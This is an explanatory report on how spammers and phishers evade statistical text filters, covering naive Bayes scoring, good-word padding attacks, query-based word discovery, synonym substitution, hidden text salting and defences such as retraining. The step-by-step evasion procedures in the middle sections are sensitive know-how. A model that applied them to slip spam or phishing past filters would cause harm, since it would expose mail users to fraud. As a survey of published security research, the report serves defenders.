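# Spam, phishing and abusive-text filters against attackers who can write anything

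## How a text filter decides and what its attacker may write

A text filter is a program that decides whether to deliver, flag or block a message, web page or comment. Email services use filters to catch spam (unsolicited bulk advertising) and phishing (attempts to trick readers into revealing passwords or other secrets). Websites use them to catch abusive comments. Attackers know these filters exist and write with them in mind.

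Operators can respond in four broad ways. They can retrain the filter on recent messages, including the ones it missed, or make attacks more expensive. They can also try to predict the attacker's best reply, or look for a mathematical proof that no change from some defined set will alter the filter's decision. In practice, operators have relied on retraining and on raising the attacker's costs. The reasons for this, and what proof could add, depend on how a filter reaches its decision and how much freedom the attacker has in writing his text.

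### From labelled mail to a score

The first filters were lists of hand-written rules. In *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007), Brian Hayes gives the example of a rule that rejects any message with "Free softwares!!" in its subject line. The rule fails when the next message offers "Cheap softwares!!" instead. Still, in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reports that the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (legitimate messages that the filter treats as bad). But after six months of writing rules, he found the last few percent of spam very hard to recognise, and each time he tightened the rules, they caught more legitimate mail.

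The alternative is to let a program find the telltale words itself. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, described an early filter of this kind, and Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin presented another at the same conference. Graham, in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, thought Pantel and Lin's filter was the more effective of the two. It caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. For his own version, he reported fewer than 5 missed spams per 1,000 and no false positives. His figures come from his own mailbox, and because he was a programmer, it was full of words no spammer was using. Graham answered that every user should have a filter trained on their own mail anyway.

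Graham began with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, sorted by hand. His program split each message into tokens, mostly words but also pieces of the headers and formatting code, and counted how often each token occurred in each group. From these counts it computed the probability that a message containing a given token is spam. It then used the probabilities of a new message's tokens to score that message.

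The rule for combining them is called naive Bayes. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a message is spam, given the words in it:

P(spam | words) / P(legitimate | words) = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × P(words | spam) / P(words | legitimate)

Nobody can estimate the last fraction directly, because almost no exact combination of words turns up twice. The naive step is to treat the words as independent of one another within each pile. The fraction then splits into a product with one ratio per word, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

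score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter therefore adds up one fixed weight per word, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. Graham left out the first term, which amounts to assuming that a message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate before its words are considered. If p is the stored probability for a word, the word's weight is then log [p / (1 − p)].

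Take an invented message of five words, "Sorry, madam: very valuable investment", and the probabilities that Graham published for those words:

| Word | Probability of spam | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| sorry | 0.082 | −2.413 |
| madam | 0.990 | +4.595 |
| very | 0.148 | −1.754 |
| valuable | 0.823 | +1.540 |
| investment | 0.857 | +1.789 |

The weights add up to about 3.76, which converts to a probability of 0.977. Graham blocked anything above 0.9, a score of 2.20, so this message would go to the spam folder.

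One of the real spams he printed scored much closer to the spam threshold. His filter used only the fifteen most telling tokens of a message, and in this one seven spammy words contributed +21.51 and eight innocent ones −19.28, for a total of 2.23, or a spam probability of 0.9027. One more word with a probability of 0.01 would have pushed "valuable" out of the fifteen and lowered the total to −3.91, a 2% chance of spam. Spammers exploit this by padding their messages with innocent words.

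The independence assumption is false. In Graham's data, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. The formula treats the two words as separate pieces of evidence, so a message containing both words gets a 99.97% chance of being spam. Such errors push scores towards the extremes, which probably helps explain why Graham saw few probabilities in the middle of the range. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* nonetheless cites many studies in which the method worked surprisingly well.

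Several of Graham's settings came from trial and error. He ignored very rare words and assigned new words a spam probability of 0.4, reasoning that spam tends to use familiar vocabulary. He kept every word's probability between 0.01 and 0.99 so that no single word could decide the result. To avoid false positives, he also doubled every word count from legitimate mail, which lowers the weight of most words that occur in both spam and legitimate mail by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

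### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A filter can also make the opposite error, a false negative, by letting a bad message through. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. If blocking a good message does λ times as much harm as delivering a spam, the expected harm is P(spam) for delivering a message and λ × P(legitimate) for blocking it. The filter should therefore block only when the odds of spam exceed λ, or equivalently when the score exceeds log λ.

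Graham's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to λ = 9, which roughly matches his remark that for most users losing a legitimate email is an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam. Sahami and colleagues set their threshold at 0.999, so that one lost legitimate message counted as much as 999 missed spams. Their threshold is 6.91 on the log scale, so the message to madam, which scores 3.76, would get through.

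*An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* tested filters on personal email with λ, the number of times worse it is to block a legitimate message than to let spam through, set to 1, 9 and 999. As λ rose, precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) rose and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks) fell. At most settings naive Bayes still did better than a keyword filter with 95.15% precision and 53.01% recall. The right λ depends on what happens to blocked mail. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* concluded that naive Bayes was not viable if the system deletes blocked messages (λ = 999), but was useful if the sender of a blocked message has another way to reach the recipient.

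Zero errors is not a realistic target. When William Yerazunis, a specialist in text classification, sorted his own mail by hand, he was 99.84% accurate, according to the American Scientist article. Graham pointed out that a good filter makes its remaining false positives more dangerous, because people stop checking a spam folder that almost never contains legitimate mail.

### What the attacker may write

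All these error rates come from test messages that resemble the training messages. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption, and it fails when an attacker changes the messages on purpose. An average error rate can mislead even if the spammer changes nothing, because an attacker who has found a single mistake can send the same input repeatedly, as Goodfellow (2018) observes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. A filter that missed 5 in 1,000 spam messages in testing may miss all of tomorrow's spam if every message is a copy of one of those five.

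To say anything more definite about security one has to say what the attacker is allowed to do. Much of the research on fooling classifiers has used one particular set of rules, which grew out of work on image recognition. The attacker receives a correctly classified image and may alter it slightly, within a fixed mathematical distance, so that the program gets it wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty papers on defences that follow these rules and asked which real attackers are bound by them. They distinguish five kinds of input:

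- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: the attacker receives an existing example and may change it only in ways that no human could detect.
- *Content-preserving perturbation*: he receives an existing example and may change it however he likes, as long as its content survives.
- *Non-suspicious input*: he may submit anything that a human would take for a real input.
- *Content-constrained input*: he may submit anything that carries a certain payload.
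- *Unconstrained input*: he may submit anything at all.

Only the two perturbation rules involve a starting point, which is an example given to the attacker. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has one, because his customers paid to see that match. He can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, but he cannot show them a different fight. A spammer writes his message from scratch, or draws it from scratch when he sends his advertisement as a picture, and if the draft fails he can write another with hardly a word in common. The recipient never saw an earlier version to compare it with. There is therefore no original from which to measure how far the spam has moved, and a guarantee that covers every message within some small distance of a known spam does not stop the spammer from writing one outside that distance.

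Gilmer and colleagues place email spam under content constraints, along with malware, rather than with unconstrained inputs, because the message still has to advertise something. A spammer who sent pages of random innocent words would get past many filters but sell nothing. The paper's example of an unconstrained input is any object a thief holds up to a stolen phone in the hope that the face recognition will unlock it. The thief does not care what the object looks like, since nobody has to read it or buy anything from it.

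A text's payload is what it must still achieve after delivery, such as a sale for the spammer, a password for the phisher, or a hurt reader for the abusive commenter. From here on, this report uses "unconstrained attacker" more loosely than the list above does, to mean an attacker who doesn't have to start from an assigned text or stay close to one, but who may still have a payload to deliver. In the stricter vocabulary, he can send any content-constrained input.

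How much the payload constrains an attacker is debatable. Graham's whole plan relied on this constraint. He argued that spammers can get around any other barrier, but "they have to deliver their message", so they cannot evade software that recognises it. He expected good filters to reduce the sales pitch to a friendly line and a web link, which would attract few buyers. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) likewise note in *The security of machine learning* that heavily disguised spam may sell less, so there is probably a limit to how much disguise is worthwhile.

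The payload depends on what a person understands, but the filter works on tokens. No program can list every text that would sell a given pill. Gilmer and colleagues likewise know of no obvious function that can tell whether altering an image has preserved its content. Graham's argument holds only if the sales pitch affects the features the filter measures. It did in the spam he collected, but it must also do so in whatever spammers write in response to the filter.

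Some experimental evidence suggests that the choice of rules for the attacker matters, though it comes from pictures of handwritten digits, not email. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for such pictures, which was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in the brightness of every pixel. When they ignored that limit and altered the background freely while keeping the digit readable, the defence failed every time. In a second attack, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, without using any knowledge of how the classifier worked. The median number of attempts before it made a mistake was six. Spammers are less constrained than these attacks, which had to start from a given digit and preserve it.

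### Any message, or this one

The spammer's freedom also depends on whether he has a particular text to deliver. Gilmer and colleagues credit Barreno and colleagues with distinguishing the sender who needs one specific message to arrive from the sender who just wants to get something through the filter. In Barreno and colleagues' example, a "shifty spammer" who needs a specific message disguises it until it passes. A spammer who will settle for any message can alter several different campaigns, see which of them evades the filter and drop the rest, although he must take care that the flood of trial messages does not reveal him.

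As a rough estimate, suppose a filter misses 5 spams in 1,000 and each new draft has that same chance of getting through. A sender with one fixed text will probably fail, but a sender who is content with any text needs about 200 drafts on average to find one that passes, which he can then mail to everybody. Filters trained separately for each user would reduce this advantage, because a draft that passes in one mailbox may fail in another. Graham counted this among the merits of personal filters.

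Researchers use *targeted* in two conflicting senses. Barreno and colleagues call the attack with one specific message *targeted* and the other *indiscriminate*. Gilmer and colleagues use *targeted* for an attack that must produce one specific wrong answer, such as a cat labelled as a dog, and they class spam as untargeted. Biggio and Roli warn about this clash in *Wild Patterns* (2017). The second sense has little use for spam when there are only two labels, because "legitimate" is the only wrong answer a spam message can receive.

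### Who moves first

Gilmer and colleagues observe that spam is a repeated game. The spammer faces the filter every day, and the defender can change it between rounds. Barreno and colleagues describe this formally. In a single round, the defender picks a learning procedure, the attacker then picks a way of generating messages, and the filter's mistakes determine each player's loss. When the game repeats, both players see what happened in earlier rounds, and each tries to keep their total loss low over all of them. A filter that does badly in one round can still do well over a year if the defender fixes it quickly.

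Whichever side commits first, the spammer or the defender, is at a disadvantage. If the spammer settles on a recipe for writing spam that ignores the filter, even a clever recipe produces messages with statistical patterns, and the defender can collect a sample and train on it. Goodfellow says that the defender usually wins this version. If the defender fixes the filter first and the spammer writes against it, the filter has to classify correctly every message the spammer might think of. Goodfellow calls this version extremely difficult and says it is the main reason the problem was still unsolved when he wrote.

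A mail service alternates between moving first and responding to spammers. In the morning, it has already moved by putting a filter into operation, which spammers can study. By evening, spammers have sent their messages and users have reported some of the spam that got through, so the service can respond in its next round of training. Its losses depend on how much spam gets through before that training takes effect.

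Biggio and colleagues distinguish between *reactive* and *proactive* defenders. A reactive defender analyses the attacks that have arrived and then updates the filter, typically by retraining it on the new samples or adding features that detect the new trick. Before releasing the filter, a proactive defender works out which attacks are most likely, simulates them, measures the damage and prepares countermeasures where they seem necessary. A 2004 filter by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues goes further and computes the spammer's best reply.

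Advocates of proactive defence argue that retraining cannot stop an attack that nobody has seen before, and Biggio and Roli describe the history of spam as a series of such attacks. Biggio and colleagues claim only that proactive defence typically delays each step of the race between attacker and designer, because the attacker needs more time and skill to find the next weakness. It also covers only the attacks that the designer thought to simulate, a serious limitation against someone who may write anything that sells.

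*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) recommends modelling the attacker in advance, but notes in a footnote that a purely reactive defence can compete with a proactive one in certain abstract models. The learner in those models minimises regret, meaning that over many rounds it does almost as well as the best single strategy chosen with hindsight.

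## Adding innocent words to spam

A spammer can lower a message's naive Bayes score without changing his sales pitch by adding *good words*, which are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. Between 2002 and 2006, filter authors and vendors disagreed about whether this works. It turned out to depend on how the spammer finds the words and how many people share the filter.

### The argument over personal filters

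In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) argued that padding spam with innocent words would fail. His filter counted only fifteen words in each email, and a neutral word such as "onion" would not displace "viagra" from them, however often the spammer repeated it. The spammer would need words that are strongly innocent for the recipient, such as the names of friends or the jargon of a job, and Graham thought spammers had no way of finding these out. By August 2003 spammers were adding innocent words anyway, and in *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

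Jeremy Bowers disagreed in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, a reply to Graham's original plan. He predicted that spammers would train their own Bayesian filters on public samples of mail and rewrite their messages until they passed. He expected Bayesian spam filters to fail less than a year after wide deployment. That was too pessimistic. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) wrote that users of POPFile, a Bayesian filter, still reported that it missed less than 1% of their spam on average. But researchers soon tried versions of the attack Bowers had described.

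In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that people's opinions on padding matched what they were selling. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, said that padding worked. Process Software, whose product was Bayesian, said that it had little effect, as did Graham. Graham-Cumming also had a stake because he wrote POPFile, but he had tested whether padding worked by attacking POPFile himself.

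In a *passive* attack, the spammer gets no feedback from the filter. Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. In an *active* attack, the spammer sends test messages and learns from the results. Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each with different random words and a web bug (a remote image whose download shows the sender that someone has opened the message). Whenever a copy got through, he used its words to train a second filter, which a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) calls "evil". This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam into his inbox. This version of the attack fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

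The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A participant in the online discussion *spam classification breaker* guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott, and saw this as one reason why personal filters are hard to beat. But Skip Montanaro, in a message quoted by Graham-Cumming (2004) in *spam classification breaker*, pointed out that a spammer could skip the 10,000 emails and take the words from the target's web pages and public posts, which spammers' programs already visited to collect addresses. A spammer could also send the spam as a reply to something the target had posted to a mailing list, with the target's own text attached. The participant who described this trick had seen it in real spam, but rarely. It costs more than sending one email to millions of people, and it makes a poor sales pitch.

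Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), tested padding on two other filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They added between 10 and 400 words to one short spam advertising spyware removal, making 1,000 versions at each length. CRM114 caught them all. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", gave that label to 978 of the 1,000 versions with 100 random dictionary words and passed none as legitimate. With 100 words from a list of common English words, it passed 943. Training SpamBayes on the unpadded spam beforehand reduced this to 735, but with 200 common words all 1,000 versions passed with or without that training.

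Graham-Cumming reports that critics objected that the test emails had very little header information (the lines recording a message's sender and route), which most Bayesian filters use heavily. Malayter had observed in *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters* (2003) that headers and web links often gave padded spam away despite the random words. Wittel and Wu also started from a single spam, so their test shows that SpamBayes could fail but not how often it would. A message's score also depends a lot on the mail each user has trained the filter on. In *Weird Spam* (2004), Meyer discusses a message full of random words that scored 1% on one person's copy of SpamBayes and 99% on his own.

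### Guessing good words without feedback

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), studied padding with far more data. They had 500,000 messages from before May 2004 that volunteer Hotmail users had labeled as spam or legitimate. They tested on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (*maxent*), on about 290,000 features, mostly words. Both filters add up one weight per word, but maxent sets all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Maxent missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes when both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek used this high false positive rate for all their comparisons, and explained that some of the apparent errors came from users mislabelling their mail. When they briefly tried 5%, the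 filters were easier to attack.

Each filter served every user, because individual users had labelled too few messages to train their own, so the experiment doesn't test Graham's claim about personal filters. But in the same essay Graham recommended shared filters for most people. He urged AOL and Microsoft to start their customers off with filters trained on everybody's mail, because the people most likely to answer spam were the least likely to train a filter.

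To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

Random dictionary words had the opposite effect. On average, adding 132 of them raised a spam's naive Bayes score by one point. By then most email was spam, and many spams contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail. Guillion and Graham-Cumming add that legitimate mail uses a more restricted vocabulary. Zdziarski (2004), in *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, had already remarked that padding spam with random words made it easier for the more modern filters to identify.

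Common words worked better, but the spammer needed a lot of them. Lowd and Meek took frequent words from Reuters news articles, written and spoken British English, and Usenet discussion forums. The median spam needed between 845 and 2,110 of these words to get through, depending on the source and the filter, because many common words are also common in spam and so have weights close to zero.

The best passive method corrects for this by ranking words according to a ratio:

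frequency in ordinary English / frequency in spam

The spammer picks the words with the highest ratio of frequency in news articles or forum posts to frequency in spam. Naive Bayes computes its weights in a very similar way, but compares spam with people's private email, which the spammer replaces with news articles or forum posts. Spam is easy to get, and Lowd and Meek used a public archive of it, leaving out words that never appeared there. Adding 112 words from the Reuters list was enough to get the median spam past naive Bayes, and 149 words from the Usenet list were enough to get it past maxent.

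These two figures apply only if the spammer picks the right source for the filter he is attacking. He would have needed 735 words from the Reuters list against maxent, and 257 from the Usenet list against naive Bayes. A spammer who didn't know which filter he faced would have done best with the list from spoken English, which took 159 words for naive Bayes and 256 for maxent. All these numbers are estimates from the filters' weights, not counts of delivered messages.

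### Finding good words with test messages

An attacker with an account behind the filter can do better, because he can send messages to himself and see which ones the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek's active attacks start with one legitimate message that gets through and one spam message that is blocked.

The attacker first uses a procedure called *FindWitness* to find two messages on either side of the filter's threshold. He starts with a legitimate message and changes it into a spam message one word at a time, removing the words that the spam does not contain and then adding the spam's words. He checks the filter's verdict after every change and stops as soon as the filter blocks the message. The last two versions differ by a single word, so one is barely legitimate and the other barely spam.

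*First-N* then adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely-spam message. If the message now passes, the word is good and goes on the list, until the list has N words. The attack can fail if FindWitness's last change involved a very heavily weighted word, because the barely-spam message may then be too far above the threshold for any one good word to bring it below the threshold. Lowd and Meek found this rare, and the attacker can start again with another pair.

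First-N finds words that are good, but not necessarily the best ones. *Best-N* also ranks them:

1. It finds all the good words as First-N does, and finds spammy words by adding dictionary words to the barely-legitimate message and noting which ones get it blocked.
2. It adds one spammy word to the barely-spam message, then tries each good word with it. Only a good word heavy enough to outweigh the spammy word will get the message through.
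3. If too few good words pass this test to fill the list, it keeps them all and looks for the rest among the weaker ones. Otherwise it discards the weaker words and continues with the stronger.
4. It repeats this with other spammy words until it has the best N, or until ten spammy words in a row have made no difference. In that case it fills the remaining places from the good words still under consideration.

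The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Suppose a spam message scores 1.00 above the maxent threshold, and Best-N has found nine words with an average weight of −0.112. Adding all nine lowers the score by 1.008, which puts the message 0.008 below the threshold, so the filter classifies it as legitimate. Words in the best passive list have an average weight of about −0.0067, so adding nine of those would leave the message about 0.94 above the threshold.

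Maxent was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to beat with test messages, because it gave some features much larger weights. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained maxent with a setting that keeps weights small, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. Maxent was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes, and they expected shrinking the weights further to make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

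Whether the test messages are worth sending depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts. Best-N's 68,987 test messages would add less than 1% to a mailing of 10 million, but would come to 69 per account if the filter guarded 1,000. Against maxent, switching from First-N to Best-N takes almost 65,000 more test messages and reduces the number of words added to each spam by 11.

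Part of Graham's argument therefore still holds. A spammer can find out what one person's filter accepts, as Graham-Cumming did with 10,000 messages, but selling to one person isn't worth that effort. Wittel and Wu likewise considered Graham-Cumming's attack impractical against a single user, but thought it might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter.

### Working out a filter's weights

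In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked more generally how much an attacker can learn about a filter from its verdicts alone. They considered linear filters, such as naive Bayes and maxent, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

If the attacker can vary each feature by any amount, he can recover the weights almost exactly. He starts with a message whose distance from the threshold he knows, measured in units of one reference feature's weight. He then increases or decreases another feature until the filter's verdict changes. If the message is one unit from the threshold and the verdict changes after he moves the feature by 4, that feature has a quarter of the reference weight. By repeating this for every feature, he learns all the weights up to a common scale, using a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the size of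 the problem.

The attacker wants to learn the filter's weights so that he can get his message past it. Lowd and Meek assume that he has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and that every change makes it less valuable to him. If features can be adjusted continuously and the value lost is proportional to the size of each change, he loses the least by changing only one feature, the one whose weight is largest relative to the value lost per unit of change.

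Guillion and Graham-Cumming demonstrated an attack of this kind on POPFile, which counted every repetition of a word, whereas filters such as SpamBayes count a word once per message. They took a spam that POPFile had correctly blocked and added the word "one" a thousand times. The word was only slightly more typical of legitimate mail than of spam, with probabilities of 0.536 and 0.464, so each repetition lowered the message's log score by about 0.143. The thousand repetitions lowered the score by 142.75, from 8.67 to about −134, which corresponds to a spam probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹, the value POPFile displayed. By the same arithmetic, 61 repetitions would have been enough to bring the score below zero.

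The two also looked at the 100 most common English words that POPFile did not already ignore. In the records of several long-time users, 50% to 80% of these words leaned towards legitimate mail. Graham was right that the most innocent words are personal, but a spammer could get past POPFile with a slightly innocent word that most people share. The two suggested ignoring more common words, capping how often one word can count, or dropping words with a probability close to 0.5.

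If the filter only checks whether a word is present, the attacker cannot adjust that word's effect gradually. *Adversarial Learning* proves that finding out whether a particular word can ever change the verdict is then NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. To test a word with a tiny weight, the attacker needs a message just below the threshold, and finding other words whose weights add up to the right total amounts to solving subset sum, a well-known hard problem.

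The attacker doesn't need to solve it, though. Suppose he minds every added or removed word equally. He starts with a legitimate message and changes it toward his ideal spam, keeping a change only if the filter still accepts the message. He removes differences from the ideal where he can, and replaces two differences with one whenever possible. Lowd and Meek prove that when no such step is left, the message differs from the ideal by at most twice the smallest possible number of words. If it differed by more, at least one change in the best solution would help the message pass the filter more than the two least useful changes in the current one combined, so he could still replace those two with it.

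On the Hotmail filters, the method did better than this guarantee. Using a 23,000-word dictionary, it disguised a spam message with a median of 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maxent. Half of the solutions were within 17% of the minimum, and none was more than 50% above it. The method used a median of about 261,000 test messages for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maxent. Restricting the search to 1,000 common words reduced these medians to about 25,000 and 10,000. All these figures exclude runs that failed at the start because the attacker could not find a first pair of messages (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maxent).

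This attacker is more restricted than many spammers because he is assumed to have an ideal message. Lowd and Meek mention the opposite extreme, in which all messages are equally good to him. He then needs no test messages, because he already has a message that passes the filter.

### Retraining on padded spam

In *Good Word Attacks*, Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. A filter could look for strings of unrelated words, but the spammer can copy paragraphs rich in good words from the internet, or have a language model write sentences around such words. A filter could also give random wrong answers to confuse the spammer, but he can repeat his tests and average the results, and the randomness makes the filter misclassify more of everyone's mail.

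To test it, they split their 10,000 test messages in half and padded the spam in one half with random words from a list of 1,000 that First-N or Best-N had found. They added one word at a time until each message passed the filter, and restored the original message if 100 words were not enough. They then retrained the filters on the old training data and this half, which they duplicated to give it more weight, and tested them on the other half.

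Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 62.52% less spam under First-N padding and 87.22% less under Best-N padding. Maxent blocked 99.76% and 99.94% less, respectively. Retraining reversed almost all of these losses. In the worst case, retrained maxent blocked 0.15% less padded spam than the original filter had blocked without padding. In every other case, the retrained filter did slightly better than the original.

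The recovery is impressive, but Lowd and Meek do not report learning new word lists from the retrained filters, so the test shows only that a filter can learn to recognise words from lists it has already encountered. A spammer with an account can run First-N again on the new filter, and they write only that "we assume (and hope!)" retraining is faster than his search for a new list. They also chose how many times to duplicate the padded messages by looking at performance on test data, which may make the result look somewhat better than it is. *Adversarial Learning* ends with the open question of whether what an attacker learns about a filter today will be useful tomorrow.

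Even so, retraining adds to the spammer's work. If a new filter makes the old list useless every week, a spammer who relies on Best-N has to send about 60,000 more test messages each time. That might still be worth the effort against a filter with many millions of users.

In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) padded half of the spam in their training data with words from a list of 1,000 good words. With 30 or more added words per message, padding then made new spam easier to catch. They warn that training on padded spam helps only if later spam uses the same good words. They also describe a 2005 experiment in which Webb and colleagues mixed spam with portions of legitimate messages. The accuracy of four filters fell from as high as 98% to between 50% and 75%, and improved again after training on such mixtures.

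### Keeping the padding away from the pitch

Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a defence that would work without having seen padded spam before. Their filter divides each message into parts and blocks it if any part is spam. In their model, the probability that a message is legitimate is the product of the probabilities for its parts:

P(message is legitimate) = P(part 1 is legitimate) × P(part 2 is legitimate) × …

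For example, a spam message might contain a sales pitch that has a 5% chance of being legitimate and a block of padding that has a 99% chance. A naive Bayes filter adds their log-odds of spam, 2.94 and −4.60, and gets −1.65, or a 16% chance of spam. A filter that uses the product rule multiplies the chances of being legitimate, gets 0.05 × 0.99 = 4.95%, and blocks the message.

How well this works depends on how the filter divides the message. Simply cutting it in half was not enough, because a long block of good words spilled over into both halves. The best method put spammy, neutral and innocent words into separate groups, wherever they stood in the message. Jorgensen and colleagues tested it on 36,674 emails from a public collection and added up to 500 good words to half of the spam. They held precision at 0.9 and measured recall, the share of spam that each filter caught:

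| Filter | Recall, no padding | Recall, 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Words in separate groups | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Message cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Half of the spam had no padding, so naive Bayes's recall of 0.5 suggests that it missed nearly all the padded messages. The bottom three filters are standard methods that score each message as a whole.

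When Jorgensen and colleagues made a filter ignore good words altogether, padding spam with them had no effect, but the filter never caught more than about three quarters of the spam. Good words let a filter accept an email from a colleague that mentions "mortgage". A filter that ignores them has to let more spam through to avoid blocking such mail.

Grouping the words didn't fully protect the filter either. Jorgensen and colleagues tested an attacker who had the filter's training data and word list, and padded every spam with all the good words on the list. The filter's recall fell to 0.743 and its precision to 0.772, while the three standard filters caught less than 6% of the spam. The researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes, but thought no real spammer would know that much.

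Their defence works only if the sales pitch contains spammy words. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), had already tried to remove such words. Their program used a thesaurus to swap each word with a high spam probability for a less suspicious synonym. The spammer doesn't need feedback from the target's filter if different people's filters score words similarly. To see whether this was plausible, the researchers compared three spam archives month by month and found that on average about 80 of the 100 most frequent words in one month were also among the top 100 in another.

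They tested the program on 100 spams, with all headers removed except the subject line. The table shows how many got through each filter before and after the most effective version of the attack, which also disguised the spelling of some words.

| Filter | Original text | After substitution |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 25 | 32 |
| DSPAM | 25 | 56 |
| Gmail | 15 | 23 |

DSPAM, which relied mainly on a Bayesian score, was affected most. SpamAssassin also checked web links against lists of known spam sites, and a single listed link could be enough to block a message whatever its wording. The substitution still weakened SpamAssassin's Bayesian component, reducing the share of messages with the highest spam score from 30% to 2%.

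The synonyms weakened the sales pitch. The program turned "weight loss results" into "weight passing results" and offered "locomote" for "go". It found no synonym for about a quarter of the words it tried to replace, and brand names such as Viagra have none. Karlberger and colleagues suggested that a person could pick out the versions that sounded natural. A spammer who writes fluently could also avoid the suspicious words, which is harder for some products than for others. Graham doubted that anyone could sell a mortgage without words such as "mortgage" or "rate", but he had already seen advertisements for a dating service that were statistically indistinguishable from a personal email, apart from the link and the headers.

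### Padding the reader cannot see

Visible padding makes a message look odd, so spammers often hide it. In a 2003 talk on spammers' tricks, Graham-Cumming described a method called "Invisible Ink", which places random words before the formatted part of the message. Other spammers used nearly white text. SpamBayes developers discussed ignoring such text, but according to Malayter they rejected most proposals because these did not help the filter catch more spam.

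Spammers and phishers still do this. In January 2025 Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported an increase in what it calls *hidden text salting*, in which the sender adds irrelevant characters or paragraphs and hides them with CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages and formatted email. Security Affairs' *Attackers use CSS to create evasive phishing messages* covers a second Talos report, from March 2025, whose examples were seen from the second half of 2024 to February 2025. Talos' *Too salty to handle*, a follow-up later that year, describes the technique as widespread in malicious email.

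Some of these messages get past current filters. TechRadar's *Hidden text "salting" is letting hackers craft devious email attacks* describes a Talos case in which hidden French words led Microsoft's Exchange Online Protection to let a message through. One case doesn't show how many similar messages the filter stopped. Cisco Talos says hidden text is a substantial challenge even for advanced defences that use machine learning. Cisco sells email security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, much as the vendors had in 2006.

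Hiding the padding keeps readers from seeing it, but it also gives the filter something new to look for. Talos found hidden content far more often in spam and other malicious email than in legitimate mail. According to TechRadar, Talos researchers recommend checking a message's structure as well as its words, for example for heavy use of styling that makes text invisible. But some legitimate emails also contain hidden text, so a filter that blocked every message with hidden text would block some legitimate mail.

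## Misspelled and disguised words

A spammer who adds good words leaves the sales pitch unchanged and tries to outweigh it. Spammers can also use *obfuscation*, which changes the spelling, encoding or display of words in the pitch so that the filter can't read them but people still can. Unlike using a synonym, obfuscation keeps the brand name, so anyone who can make out "V1@gra" knows what is for sale.

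A word-based filter has weights only for the tokens in its training mail. Graham's filter gives new tokens a default probability of 0.4, which is a weight of −0.405. In the invented message "Sorry, madam: very valuable investment", which scored 3.76, the word "madam" contributed +4.595. If the sender writes "m4dam" instead, −0.405 replaces +4.595 and the score falls to −1.24, or a 22% chance of spam. In a longer message, the new token would usually not count, because the filter uses only the fifteen tokens farthest from neutral and 0.4 is close to neutral.

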